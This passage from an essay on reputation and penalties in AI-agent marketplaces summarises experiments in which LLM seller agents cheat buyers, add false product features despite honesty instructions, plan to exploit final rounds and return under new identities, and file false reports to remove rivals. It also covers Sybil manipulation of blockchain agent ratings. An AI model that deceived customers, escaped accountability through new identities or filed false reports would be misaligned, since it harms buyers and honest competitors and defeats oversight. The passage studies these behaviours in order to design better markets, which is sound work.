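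In a longer version, the same eight agents traded for 16 rounds. In some markets the sellers were anonymous, and in others buyers could recognise them from earlier rounds, but each buyer knew only about its own dealings with them. The table includes results from an earlier experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in which people played almost the same game.

| Sellers | Undertreatment: anonymous | Undertreatment: recognisable | Overcharging: anonymous | Overcharging: recognisable |
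|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 79% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 99.8% | 87% | 62% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise the joint payoff | 6% | 3% | 7% | 7% |

Human sellers cheated less when buyers could recognise them. Recognition had no consistent effect on the GPT-5.1 sellers, but one sentence about their goal nearly eliminated undertreatment. Such a sentence can lose money for the seller's owner. Sellers that maximised the joint payoff set prices so low that the four together lost about 60 over the 16 rounds.

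The game is a hard test of reputation because everyone knows when it will end. A purely calculating seller would reason backward from the last round, like the data seller with a known closing date, and cheat from the first round.

### Buyers that look at the price

The buyers could notice undertreatment because they saw when a treatment had failed. But GPT-5.1 buyers mostly took part whenever the price was low enough. When they could recognise sellers that maximised their own payoff, they paid 4.11 on average. Those sellers undertreated every big problem, so a treatment worked about half the time and left the buyer with an average gain of 5 − 4.11 = 0.89, less than the 1.6 it could have had by not taking part. Erlei and Meub conclude that the buyers did not discipline dishonest sellers. The sellers' cheating is therefore no evidence that they ignored the future, because they lost little future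 business by cheating.

Changing sellers would not have helped these buyers much, because all four sellers cheated. To do better, the buyers would have had to leave the market. People found this difficult too. With recognisable sellers, the human buyers earned 0.94 a round on average, also less than they would have by staying out.

The GPT-5.1 buyers chose on price, which removed much of the profit a seller would lose if a customer left, and so may have encouraged cheating. A seller that always gives the right treatment has average costs of 4. Buyers paid recognisable sellers with no stated goal an average of 4.63, which would leave such a seller a profit of 0.63 per visit. Undertreating a big problem saves 4, so a customer would have to return at least seven more times for the seller to earn more by treating them properly. At the 5.80 that human buyers paid, three more visits would be enough.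 Klein and Leffler make the same point about the premium that keeps a firm honest.

The buyers also missed a warning in the prices. In a version where sellers had to charge for the treatment they actually gave, sellers with no stated goal asked about 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the thorough one. Every buyer took part, even though sellers would earn 2 on the cheap treatment and only 1 on the thorough one, so buyers could predict that they would always get the cheap one.

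The study's income figures are less reliable than its fraud rates for judging the effect of reputation. Buyers facing sellers that maximised their own payoff earned 160 in total when the sellers were anonymous, but only 55 when buyers could recognise them. Yet in both cases prices were almost the same and the sellers undertreated every big problem. The difference in income is probably due to chance variation in the number of small problems.

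Buyer agents may also settle on a seller before they have compared several. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to 100 customers looking for restaurants or building contractors among up to 300 businesses. In a test with competing offers, every model chose the first offer it received 60 to 100 per cent of the time. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Longer lists led to worse purchases. When the search returned 100 results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

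This market had no ratings, and the agents did not learn from past dealings, so the experiment doesn't test reputation directly. It does suggest that publishing sellers' records may not be enough to make buyers compare them. A dishonest seller that replies fastest could win the order before an honest one has made an offer. The marketplace could collect several offers and show them together, each with the seller's record.

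Some buyers also accepted sellers' made-up credentials, such as a mention in the Michelin restaurant guide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every kind of manipulation that Bansal and colleagues tried, while GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable to several.

### Sellers that do not learn from lost sales

A marketplace often can't check a seller's claims, for example that a jacket is fully waterproof. It may have only complaints to go on, and some of those will be mistaken. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for this situation. Each seller has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which recovers gradually. In each round the penalty lowers it by

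c(1 + 3.6r) × max(0, D − 0.075)

where D is the share of buyers who complain and c sets the general severity.

The 0.075 protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. If 5 per cent of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, an honest seller's complaint rate will be around 5 per cent, so the marketplace tolerates rates up to 7.5 per cent. It can estimate the rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints, as long as nearly honest sellers are the largest group.

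The factor 1 + 3.6r makes the penalty harsher for sellers with good reputations. Buyers check a trusted seller's claims less closely, so the same lies produce fewer complaints. If 17.5 per cent of buyers complain, a seller with no reputation loses 0.1c and one with a perfect reputation loses 0.46c. The number 3.6 is based on an assumption, not data, about how much less closely buyers check.

Yang and colleagues tried this penalty in simulated markets with products from real brand catalogues. Each seller saw some of a product's true features and wrote a listing to compete with its rivals. The sellers ran on Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini or Gemini-2.5-Flash. When sellers were under pressure to win sales, 63 to 80 per cent of the features they added were false, even with an instruction to be honest. Of the six wordings of the instruction tested, only a warning about the reputation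 penalty helped much, and it worked only on GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

The new penalty did not reduce honest sellers' sales. The beta rule, which counts kept and broken promises, reduced them by 4 per cent, and a strong flat penalty reduced them by 9 per cent. The new penalty also protected buyers by reducing dishonest sellers' sales, but by itself it hardly changed what those sellers wrote, and they went on lying. Buyers' behaviour does not explain this, because the simulation cut a seller's sales automatically when its reputation fell.

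The sellers changed their behavior only when the software also gave them a short note after any round in which their reputation had dropped. The note, which did not mention honesty, reminded the seller to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have lowered them. With the penalty and a version of the note that stayed in memory, the share of false additions fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points in the two closed ones. A general note given at the same times had almost no effect. When the note did not stay in memory, sellers began lying again once their reputations recovered.

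Explaining the rule in advance was much less effective. When the prompt stated in every round that false claims would damage sellers' reputations and sales, about half of their additions were still false. These sellers could respond to lost business, but apparently they needed a reminder to look for its cause. In an open system, the seller's owner would have to add that reminder, and has a reason to do so if lying is reducing sales.

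In a separate test, the same four models acted as buyers and chose between an honest listing and one for the same product with invented features. When the false listing had just one invented feature, Gemma-3-27B preferred it 80 per cent of the time, and the other three did so at least 95 per cent of the time. The models saw only the two listings, so they seem to have lacked information rather than been reluctant to punish.

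### What a shared record changes

Models can respond to a partner's reputation when they have clear information about it. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated 58.5 per cent of the time with partners that had a good reputation and 33.4 per cent of the time with those that had a bad one. Partners with a bad reputation received less cooperation but were far from completely excluded.

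*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder case, in which no two agents meet more than once. One agent, the donor, can give up some of its own payoff to give its partner, the recipient, a larger benefit. In the next round, each agent switches roles and gets a new partner, so a recipient can never repay its donor. In the version with a shared record, the recipient posts a public comment on what the donor did.

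If agents help only those with a clean record, helping today earns a donor help in the next round. Helping is worthwhile if the discount factor d is at least the donor's loss divided by the recipient's gain. For example, if the donor loses 1 and the recipient gains 5, d must be at least 0.2. The researchers set d at 0.99 and told the agents to maximise their own long-term payoffs. The table shows how often donors helped when the game had no fixed end.

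| Model | No shared record | With public comments |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Zhu and colleagues call the first four reasoning models, meaning that they work through a problem before answering. These models mostly refused to help when the game had a known end, even with public comments, and they helped less when d was lower, so they took the future into account. Some chat models kept helping in games with a known end, where a selfish agent would not. When the researchers added an agent that never helped anyone, the others gradually stopped helping it.

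Agents can also use a record to choose their partners. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) let 20 GPT-4o mini agents rate one another, gossip, and decide whom to stay connected to. In a game where each agent gains by cheating its partner, these agents cooperated 93 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for agents that had neither ratings nor gossip. Agents with good reputations formed clusters and cut ties with those that cheated.

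Removing only the gossip lowered cooperation from 93 to 90 per cent, so most of the benefit came from what agents had seen for themselves. The system also prompted each agent to assess its own reputation, which may have encouraged it to behave well whatever its partners did.

A shared record is useful only if agents report bad behaviour, and some models seem to avoid doing so. In one scenario that Ren and colleagues tested, about 90 per cent of the gossip was positive. In the donation game, chat models mostly made neutral comments about donors that refused to help, while reasoning models criticised them. Reviews from polite buyer agents may therefore reveal little about a marketplace's worst sellers. The marketplace could ask for facts instead, such as whether the file arrived on time.

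### Rewards instead of fines

Polite models also seem reluctant to fine one another. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, an agent could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another, or a group without sanctions. In the first group, a member could spend one token to give another member one token or take three away.

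People in an earlier experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, while the models punished between 0 and 0.88 times. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed, and hardly ever punished anyone. This is weak evidence of leniency, because no Llama agent was a free rider and there was little to punish. In groups of OpenAI's o1-mini, agents contributed a quarter of their tokens or less in 69 per cent of cases, yet they punished only 0.6 times for every reward.

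Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are worse at cooperating. Zhu and colleagues reply that such models cooperate when doing so raises their own payoff. These results are compatible, because the software in the public goods game changed the agents' labels every round, so no agent could gain a good reputation by contributing. An o1-mini agent in the group without sanctions correctly wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. This suggests that a designer who wants reasoning models to cooperate should make cooperation increase their payoffs.

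### Sellers that plan their exit

A seller that considers the future can also tell when its reputation will stop mattering. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran markets with ten buyers and ten sellers, all using GPT-4o, for ten rounds. A good product cost the seller $4 to make and sold for $8. A poor one cost $2 and sold for $3, but a seller could pass it off as good for a $6 profit. The prompt gave sellers the number of rounds and made profit their only goal.

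When the researchers questioned the sellers before they acted, every seller planned to exploit the final rounds. In 63 per cent of cases, the answers also showed that the seller intended to discard a bad record and return under a new identity.

About 13 per cent of all sales were counterfeit, meaning a poor product sold as a good one. That is surprisingly few, because a seller that only maximised profit would have cheated on every sale. Bad ratings did not hurt sellers in this market, since buyers had more than enough money to buy everything on offer, and did. Either GPT-4o was more honest than its instructions required, or it expected buyers to react to ratings as people do.

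The researchers then let sellers back a claim with a stake, which was $8 for a product advertised as good. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim, and the seller forfeited the stake if the claim was false. A successful challenge turned the $6 profit from cheating into a $2 loss, so cheating was less profitable than honesty if buyers challenged more than a quarter of false claims. Unlike a reputation, a stake is worth as much to the seller in the last round as in the first. With stakes in place, counterfeits fell to 3 per cent of sales.

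### How much depends on the model and the prompt

Of the three explanations, buyers' failure to punish has the most support in the market experiments. Buyers kept dealing with cheats in both the credence-goods market and the market with stakes. Poor information is the better explanation where buyers have only the seller's own description, as with the invented product features. The evidence that sellers ignore the future is mixed. The sellers that needed a reminder came from four models in six-round markets. The reasoning models in the donation game needed no reminder to adjust to the length of the game and the value of later rounds.

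These conclusions may not apply to other models. In another public goods game, described in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents with no manager and no way to communicate cooperated 100 per cent of the time on Claude, 64 per cent on DeepSeek, 16 per cent on Grok and never on Qwen. Most of the models in the reputation experiments were also at least a year old by December 2026. Newer models may be better at understanding a seller's incentives and recognising when cheating is safe.

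Small changes to an experiment can also affect the results more than the penalty being tested. In the market with stakes, counterfeits under ratings alone fell from about 46 per run to fewer than 10 when sellers could exchange messages, even though the researchers had used those messages to put financial pressure on them. In the credence-goods market, the prompt for sellers without liability said they had no legal obligation to solve the buyer's problem, which may have encouraged them to undertreat.

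*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) raises a broader objection. Prompts in these experiments often explain the payoffs, and some name the game. A model has probably read about public goods games and may recognise one, so its behaviour there may not show what it would treat as a loss in ordinary work. A seller agent in a real marketplace may have only its owner's instruction to sell more files, with no payoff table. Before relying on exclusion, the marketplace would need to test whether such agents change their behaviour after losing customers.

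## What if a cheat can return under a new name?

In the market with stakes, many of the GPT-4o sellers intended to discard a bad record and return under a new identity, which is called *whitewashing*. Exclusion deters a cheat only if buyers can recognise it when it comes back. On an open marketplace, the data seller's owner may need only a new email address to open another account.

An owner can also run many accounts at once and pretend that they belong to different people, which computer scientists call a *Sybil attack*. Unlike whitewashing, which gets rid of a bad record, this is usually a way to fake a good one. The extra accounts can praise the owner's seller or stand ready to replace it.

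### Starting again with a clean record

With a discount factor of 0.9, honest trade is worth $20 to the data seller. If buyers treat a new account like any other seller, the owner can take $10 without delivering, return under a new name in the next round and trade honestly from then on, which is worth $10 + 0.9 × $20 = $28. Cheating every round under a new name would be worth $100.

Greater patience does not deter this cheating. With a discount factor of 0.99, honest trade is worth $200, but cheating once and returning under a new name is worth $208. The owner gains the same $8 in both cases because it loses only a name and keeps all its future business.

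Buyers can restore the penalty with the same six-round delay that stops an agent from cheating one partner after another. A new account's first sale then comes seven rounds after the breach, and cheating is worth

10 + 0.9⁷ × 20 ≈ $19.57

This is just below $20, so honesty pays.

But the owner could register several spare accounts today and leave them idle. By the time the seller cheats, one of the spares will have completed the six-round waiting period, and cheating will be worth $28 again. A waiting period therefore deters an owner that plans ahead only if each account also costs something to hold.

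### The cost of distrusting newcomers

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied how much cooperation can survive when people can change their names freely. As in Kandori's model, players meet in random pairs, but here everyone can see the full record of every name. A player whose partner cooperates earns 1 by cooperating and 2 by cheating. Each round, some players leave for good and the same number of newcomers arrive.

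If names are permanent, players can cooperate almost all the time by punishing only those who broke the rules in the previous round. If players can change names freely, they could in theory cooperate by threatening to stop cooperating altogether after any breach, but this threat is as fragile as Kandori's contagion.

A more robust convention requires newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players in good standing, who sometimes cheat them. Someone who misbehaves and takes a new name has to go through this again, so changing names now carries a penalty.

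Suppose a tenth of the players leave each round. By Friedman and Resnick's formula, established players then have to take advantage of newcomers in about 58 per cent of rounds. The community loses α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would bring, where α is the share of players who leave each round. The loss is about 5 per cent when a tenth leave and 11 per cent when a fifth leave. Most of it falls on newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

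Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does much better in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes. An established player must expect to earn enough more than a newcomer to deter it from cheating and coming back as one. This gap wastes least when it comes from a transfer from newcomers to established players, because the established players gain part of what the newcomers lose. For example, it would be better for a new data seller to offer its first buyers a discount than to sit idle for six rounds, which benefits nobody.

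The 5 per cent figure probably understates the problem for the data seller. In Friedman and Resnick's game, a cheat gains only as much as one round of honest cooperation earns, while the data seller gains four times its honest profit by cheating. Players in the game also have only one name at a time, so the model doesn't cover spare accounts.

People already impose such dues. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear but send goods to established buyers at once. They also describe how distrust harmed an online group for parents of premature babies. After discovering that a girl who had been writing to them for months was a fraud, members agreed to let a coordinator check that they really were such parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

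### Identifiers that nobody can replace

Marketplaces could avoid most of this distrust if sellers could promise never to change their names. Friedman and Resnick propose a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*, a pseudonym that an issuer grants to each person only once for a particular marketplace or community. They explain the method with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. The applicant writes a new pseudonym on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name.
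2. The issuer checks that this person has never had an identifier for this marketplace, then signs the envelope without opening it.
3. The carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the sheet inside.
4. The applicant opens the envelope and uses the signed pseudonym to trade.

Cryptographers can do the same electronically with a *blind signature*. The issuer knows that the applicant has an identifier but not which one. It might guess which if a new identifier appears a minute after someone applies, so applicants should wait a random time before using theirs.

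Nobody has to apply for an identifier, but buyers can refuse to trust sellers without one, so an honest seller has a good reason to apply. The method works less well if people can borrow or buy other people's identities. For software, the issuer would also have to give identifiers to owners rather than programs, since an owner can always make another program.

The marketplace must also decide how widely an identifier should apply. One identifier for the whole internet would stop a cheat from escaping a bad record by moving to another site, but it would also let anyone connect what a person says in a political forum with what they buy.

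### How reputation can tempt an agent

A cheat that returns under a new name has to rebuild its reputation, and the value of what it gave up depends on how much business that reputation attracted. Gatta and colleagues describe a reputation by its *level*, F, which measures how good the ratings are, and its *maturity*, M, which measures how much evidence supports them. Both run from 0 to 1. In their numerical examples, the value of the business an agent handles is

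v = √(F × M)

An agent with perfect ratings but a maturity of 0.01 attracts a tenth as much business as an equally rated agent with a full history.

In each round the agent chooses between two payoffs:

- Honest work brings fv, minus the cost of its effort and the cost of locking up any stake.
- Cheating brings (θ − s)v − k, after which the agent has to start again.

Here f is the agent's fee rate and θ is the share of clients' money it can steal. The stake, s, is a share of the money the agent handles, and k is the cost of re-entering the market. In the main examples, f is 0.06, θ is 0.7 and k is 0.05, and a new identity starts with a level and maturity of 0.01.

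Without a stake, an agent with a perfect, mature reputation can earn 0.06 this round before costs, or gain 0.65 by stealing, after the cost of re-entry. With a tenth as much business, it could earn 0.006 or gain 0.02 by stealing. The larger agent also has more future fees to lose, but when the discount factor is below about 0.91, the gain from stealing grows faster with the amount of business than the value of those fees does.

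Gatta and colleagues also give a formula for reputations that change very slowly. It implies that an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and no stake stays honest until it handles more than about 45 per cent of the maximum volume, and then cheats. If re-entry were free, it would cheat at any volume. A stake of about 8 per cent of the money it handles would keep it honest at any volume, assuming that locking up money costs 3 per cent of the amount each round. An agent that cared nothing about the future would need a stake of about 61 per cent. Reputation is therefore still useful in a market that requires stakes, because it greatly reduces the stake needed.

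They then used a computer to solve the full model, which also covers reputations that change faster. Larger stakes and greater patience generally narrowed the range of reputations at which cheating was worthwhile. The simple formula became less accurate when reputations changed quickly.

Another result is that cheating was generally less attractive when the cheat had to start again under a new identity than when it kept its old one with a lower score. This is because a cheat that keeps its account also keeps its long history, and one bad score may hardly lower its average. Whitewashing, or returning under a new name to escape a bad record, is worthwhile only when that record has become worse than having none. A marketplace that responds to fraud only by adding one bad rating may therefore punish the cheat less than it would by closing the account.

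A larger stake also leads an honest agent to make less effort, because each additional piece of business requires it to lock up more money. Gatta and colleagues conclude that a marketplace should set the smallest stake that prevents cheating. They suspect that a very large stake could encourage cheating if locking it up cost more than the agent earned in fees.

These numbers are illustrative rather than estimated from a market. The model also assumes that a cheat always forfeits its stake, which a real marketplace could ensure only if it could prove every breach.

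### Identity, escrow and payments on a blockchain

Software agents can already trade on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers that no single company needs to control. Anyone can open an account without giving a name, so these markets are a good place to look for whitewashing and Sybil attacks. Three open standards cover different parts of a sale.

*x402* appeared first, in May 2025. It lets a program pay for a web service within the request it sends to the server, using stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value.

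Three months later, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a way for agents to find and assess one another on Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, and on compatible ones. It has three registries:

- The *identity registry* gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services.
- The *reputation registry* stores ratings from clients.
- The *validation registry* stores the results of independent checks, for example by someone who has repeated the agent's work.

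*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) adds escrow, which holds the payment until the work is done. Each job has a client, a provider and an evaluator. The data seller would wait for the buyer to lock $10 in a program on the blockchain, then submit the file. The evaluator would then release the money to the seller or return it to the buyer. If the deadline passed without a decision, the buyer could get the money back.

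Escrow makes a new name much less useful to a cheat, but the outcome then depends on the evaluator. Crapis and colleagues provide no way to appeal the evaluator's decision, and they recommend that evaluators of valuable jobs have a reputation or a stake of their own. An evaluator that can change its name could also cheat and return under a new one.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain markets had more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026, and that x402 processed over 160 million payments in the year before June. ERC-8183 is still a draft, but *ERC-8183 Explained* (Noda, 2026), a post on a company blog, reports live versions on three blockchains by April.

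### What the ratings are worth

Far fewer agents work than are registered. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every ERC-8004 registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
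| Ratings with no proof of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of raising a score above 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

The reputation registry stops an agent's registered owner from rating it, but the owner can still do so from another account. A single rating of 100 would raise the typical agent's average above 90. Submitting that rating on Base costs less than a third of a cent, while the typical agent had received 70 cents in payments, 259 times as much. These sums are small, but cheap manipulation would matter more if agents handled larger ones.

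Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from the same source. This is suggestive but not proof, because a source such as a currency exchange could also have funded unrelated people's accounts. Other findings point the same way. On BNB Smart Chain, just 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 ratings, and some groups of accounts gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another. On Base, only 6 per cent of reviewers had made any payment of the kind x402 uses there.

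The specification of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* warns that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputations of fake agents, and leaves others to build systems that judge which reviewers to trust. The standard also lets an owner transfer an agent's identity, so a cheat might buy a good record instead of faking one. The validation registry could make ratings less important, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of it on the main networks.

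They recommend that the registry accept ratings only with evidence of a payment or a completed task. This would stop the cheapest attacks, but an owner could still use one account to buy from another and lose only the transaction fee, because the payment would return to the owner. Escrow records have the same weakness, since ERC-8183 does not prevent one owner from using three accounts to act as client, provider and evaluator.

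### Limiting what fake accounts can steal

Zhang and colleagues limit how much fake accounts can take instead of trying to identify them. In their system, agents set limits on how much money they trust one another with. A payment goes ahead only if a chain of these limits connects the buyer to the seller and has enough unused room.

Suppose honest agents have extended two $10 limits to a cheat's accounts. The cheat can create a thousand more accounts with limits of millions of dollars between them, but every payment from an honest buyer has to pass through one of the two $10 links, so honest buyers can have at most $20 at risk. Each payment uses part of a link's limit, which is restored if the buyer reports a good result and permanently lost if it reports a bad one.

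In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the money at risk stayed within the limit. Authorising a common payment cost between 4 and 21 cents, which is reasonable for a $10 file but not for a purchase of a few cents. New sellers have no links, so here too even honest newcomers must pay dues, in this case a fee to one of a few trusted agents chosen when the system starts.

### Comparing the remedies

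A marketplace can make new names expensive or hard to get. The table shows what each remedy would require of the data seller if the discount factor is 0.9 and the marketplace detects every breach.

| Remedy | What keeps the seller honest | Cost to an honest newcomer | Loss of privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Six rounds without business, if it has no spare accounts | Expected profit falls from $20 to $10.63 | None |
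| Entry fee | $8.89 for each account | Expected profit falls from $20 to $11.11 | Little |
| Stake | $8 for each outstanding order | Locks up $8, which it gets back when it leaves | Little |
| Once-only identifier | One identifier for each owner | Has to prove its identity to the issuer | The issuer knows who has an identifier, but not which one |
| Legal identity | One account for each person or company | Has to supply official documents | The marketplace can link all the owner's dealings |

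An entry fee costs the newcomer slightly less than a waiting period, and the marketplace can use the money. Nobody has to judge who cheated, because everyone pays. Friedman and Resnick point out, though, that a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep out poor but honest traders. In their example, money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. Deterring the rich would take a fee of about 111, but a poor player can expect to earn only 10 in total. A fixed fee also fails to deter a seller that can collect 100 payments before anyone complains, because the seller would gain an extra $800 by cheating.

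A stake can grow with the number of orders, and an honest seller gets it back. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, locking up $8 costs the seller only 40 cents a year. This makes a stake the best choice for a rule like delivery within 24 hours, where the marketplace can easily prove a breach. If it could prove only half of all breaches, the stake would have to double to $16. A stake is useless against breaches that nobody can prove. A stake also keeps out sellers that have no spare money, even honest ones.

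Some designers combine these remedies. In an online discussion of *ERC-8183*, a developer suggests that evaluators should serve a warm-up period and put up a minimum stake, which they would lose for bad decisions. The stake makes the warm-up period harder to evade, because an owner who keeps spare accounts has to lock up money in each one.

Banks check their customers' legal identity under "know your customer" rules, and Crapis and colleagues allow a marketplace to add such a check before a client can pay into escrow. These checks make whitewashing much harder and give a cheated buyer someone to sue. However, they exclude people without the right documents and can put others in danger. Friedman and Resnick note that people would not use an online support group for AIDS if acquaintances could learn of their illness there. Moore (2021) reports in *Online anonymity* that online discussions were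 more civil under stable pseudonyms than under real names, which suggests that keeping one name may matter more for good behaviour than revealing who is behind it.

A legal identity isn't always permanent either. A person has only one, but in many countries an owner can set up a new company for a modest fee, and the marketplace would have to find out who controls each company to link it to the owner's previous one. For ordinary sales, the marketplace could let sellers either prove who they are or put up a larger deposit. Honest sellers could then keep their privacy by tying up some money, and a cheat that returned under a new name would already have lost the deposit it made under the old one.

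## Can the penalty be turned against honest agents?

A deposit or a permanent identity makes a penalty hard to escape, for honest sellers as well as cheats. Suppose a rival convinces the marketplace that the data seller never delivered a file. The seller loses its deposit and its customers even though it kept the rule. With a discount factor of 0.9, its future sales are worth $18, so a rival that could take over all of them at the same profit would gain $18 from one false report.

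### Retaliation on eBay

Until spring 2007, eBay published every rating immediately, so a seller could respond to a buyer's negative rating with one of its own. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) studied about 700,000 transactions from seven countries and advised eBay on changing the system. When both sides left a negative rating, the seller's came second more than 85 per cent of the time. Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so about 18 hours after a negative one from the buyer, but three days after a positive one.

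A seller could retaliate against a buyer's complaint with a bad rating. This could hurt the buyer because about 65 per cent of traders both bought and sold, and eBay combined the two roles in one score. Retaliation occurred in less than 1.2 per cent of the transactions that both sides rated, but Bolton and colleagues argue that the threat of it did more damage. Unhappy buyers said nothing, or waited until the seller had rated them. Two thirds of users had a perfect record, although an earlier study estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with a fifth of transactions. Honest sellers suffered too, because so many others also had perfect records.

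The researchers tested two remedies on 192 students in a laboratory market, where the winner of each auction paid before the seller chose the quality of the goods. One remedy hid both ratings until each side had decided whether to leave one. The other kept the old ratings but let the buyer add a score from 1 to 5 that the seller could not see. A seller with a rating of 10 had about a 50 per cent chance of supplying high quality under the old system, and about an 80 per cent chance under either remedy. The extra score increased the gains from trade by 27 per cent. Hiding the ratings increased them by 16 per cent, though that increase may have been due to chance, and led both sides to leave fewer ratings.

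eBay adopted the extra scores in 2007. It published only averages, and only after a seller had received ten scores, so sellers could not tell who had criticised them. In early data from the new system, sellers answered 47 per cent of negative public ratings with a negative rating of their own. When a buyer gave the lowest scores but a positive public rating, sellers retaliated only 0.4 per cent of the time. About 15 per cent of the buyers who gave the lowest scores protected themselves this way.

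A program selling files may retaliate against buyers who complain, even though it feels no anger, because a seller known to retaliate will receive fewer complaints. A marketplace for software agents therefore has the same reason as eBay to let buyers report a missing file without exposing their own records to retaliation.

### Punishing people who cooperate

Some people also punish others for behaving well. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter adapted Fehr and Gächter's public goods game, in which students can pay to fine one another. They ran it with 1,120 students in 16 cities, and this time each group stayed together for ten rounds.

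In every city, some students fined people who had contributed at least as much as they had. This was rarest in Boston and most common in Muscat. In some cities, students fined these people as harshly as they fined free riders. The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens a round, in four of the cities.

| City | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
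| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Across all 16 cities, the more students fined cooperators, the less their groups contributed, with a correlation of −0.90. In five cities, the option to fine did not significantly change contributions.

Revenge is a likely motive. The students never learned who had fined them, but those who had just paid a fine spent more on fining people who contributed at least as much as they did. They may have guessed that the fines on free riders came from high contributors.

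Students fined cooperators more in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. The comparison covers only sixteen groups of students, so it cannot show that weak courts cause this behaviour. Soft obligations are attractive partly because they can work without courts, but this pattern suggests that honest agents may be penalised more where courts are weak. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal penalties and formal law enforcement complement rather than replace each other.

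Language models can make the same mistake. In Teo's *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), Qwen 2.5 models playing a version of this game also targeted contributors, and the option to punish had little effect.

Refusing to deal is harder to misuse than a fine, because a buyer that avoids an honest seller gives up a good purchase. Reporting a seller to the marketplace is easier to misuse, because a false report may not harm the reporter and may remove a competitor.

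### False reports among language-model agents

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested whether language-model agents would discover this. They built three competitive settings, each lasting 15 rounds:

- *Social*: 16 to 64 agents advertise products on a social network, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they prefer. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, forbid deceptive claims.
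- *Chatbot*: 16 to 64 agents compete in pairs to answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The rules, adapted from OpenAI's, forbid harmful content and misinformation.
- *Fishing*: 4 to 20 agents share a lake, and each decides how many fish to take, up to 100 a round. The stock grows back unless they take too many. The rules require sustainable fishing and honesty about catches.

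Any agent could report another and give a reason. At first, a single report removed its target, which then earned nothing for the rest of the run.

Half the agents were bad. In one version, these agents ran on a Qwen3-Next model that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on bad advice and insecure computer code unrelated to advertising, fishing or reports. The good agents ran on the same model, fine-tuned on good advice and secure code. In three other versions, the researchers gave the bad agents instructions in a prompt. In the mildest prompt, they told the agents to win at all costs. In the next, they hinted that the agents could use the rules to eliminate competitors, and in the most explicit, they told the agents to do this by filing reports.

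The fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules much more often than the good ones and, in the social and chatbot settings, also filed many more false reports. One bad agent planned to report a competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, showed the same pattern.

In the fishing setting, however, the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the reporters' self-interest. An advertiser benefits from the removal of any competitor, because honest and dishonest ones both attract votes. A careful fishing agent leaves plenty for everyone else, so the others benefit most from the removal of one that takes too many fish.

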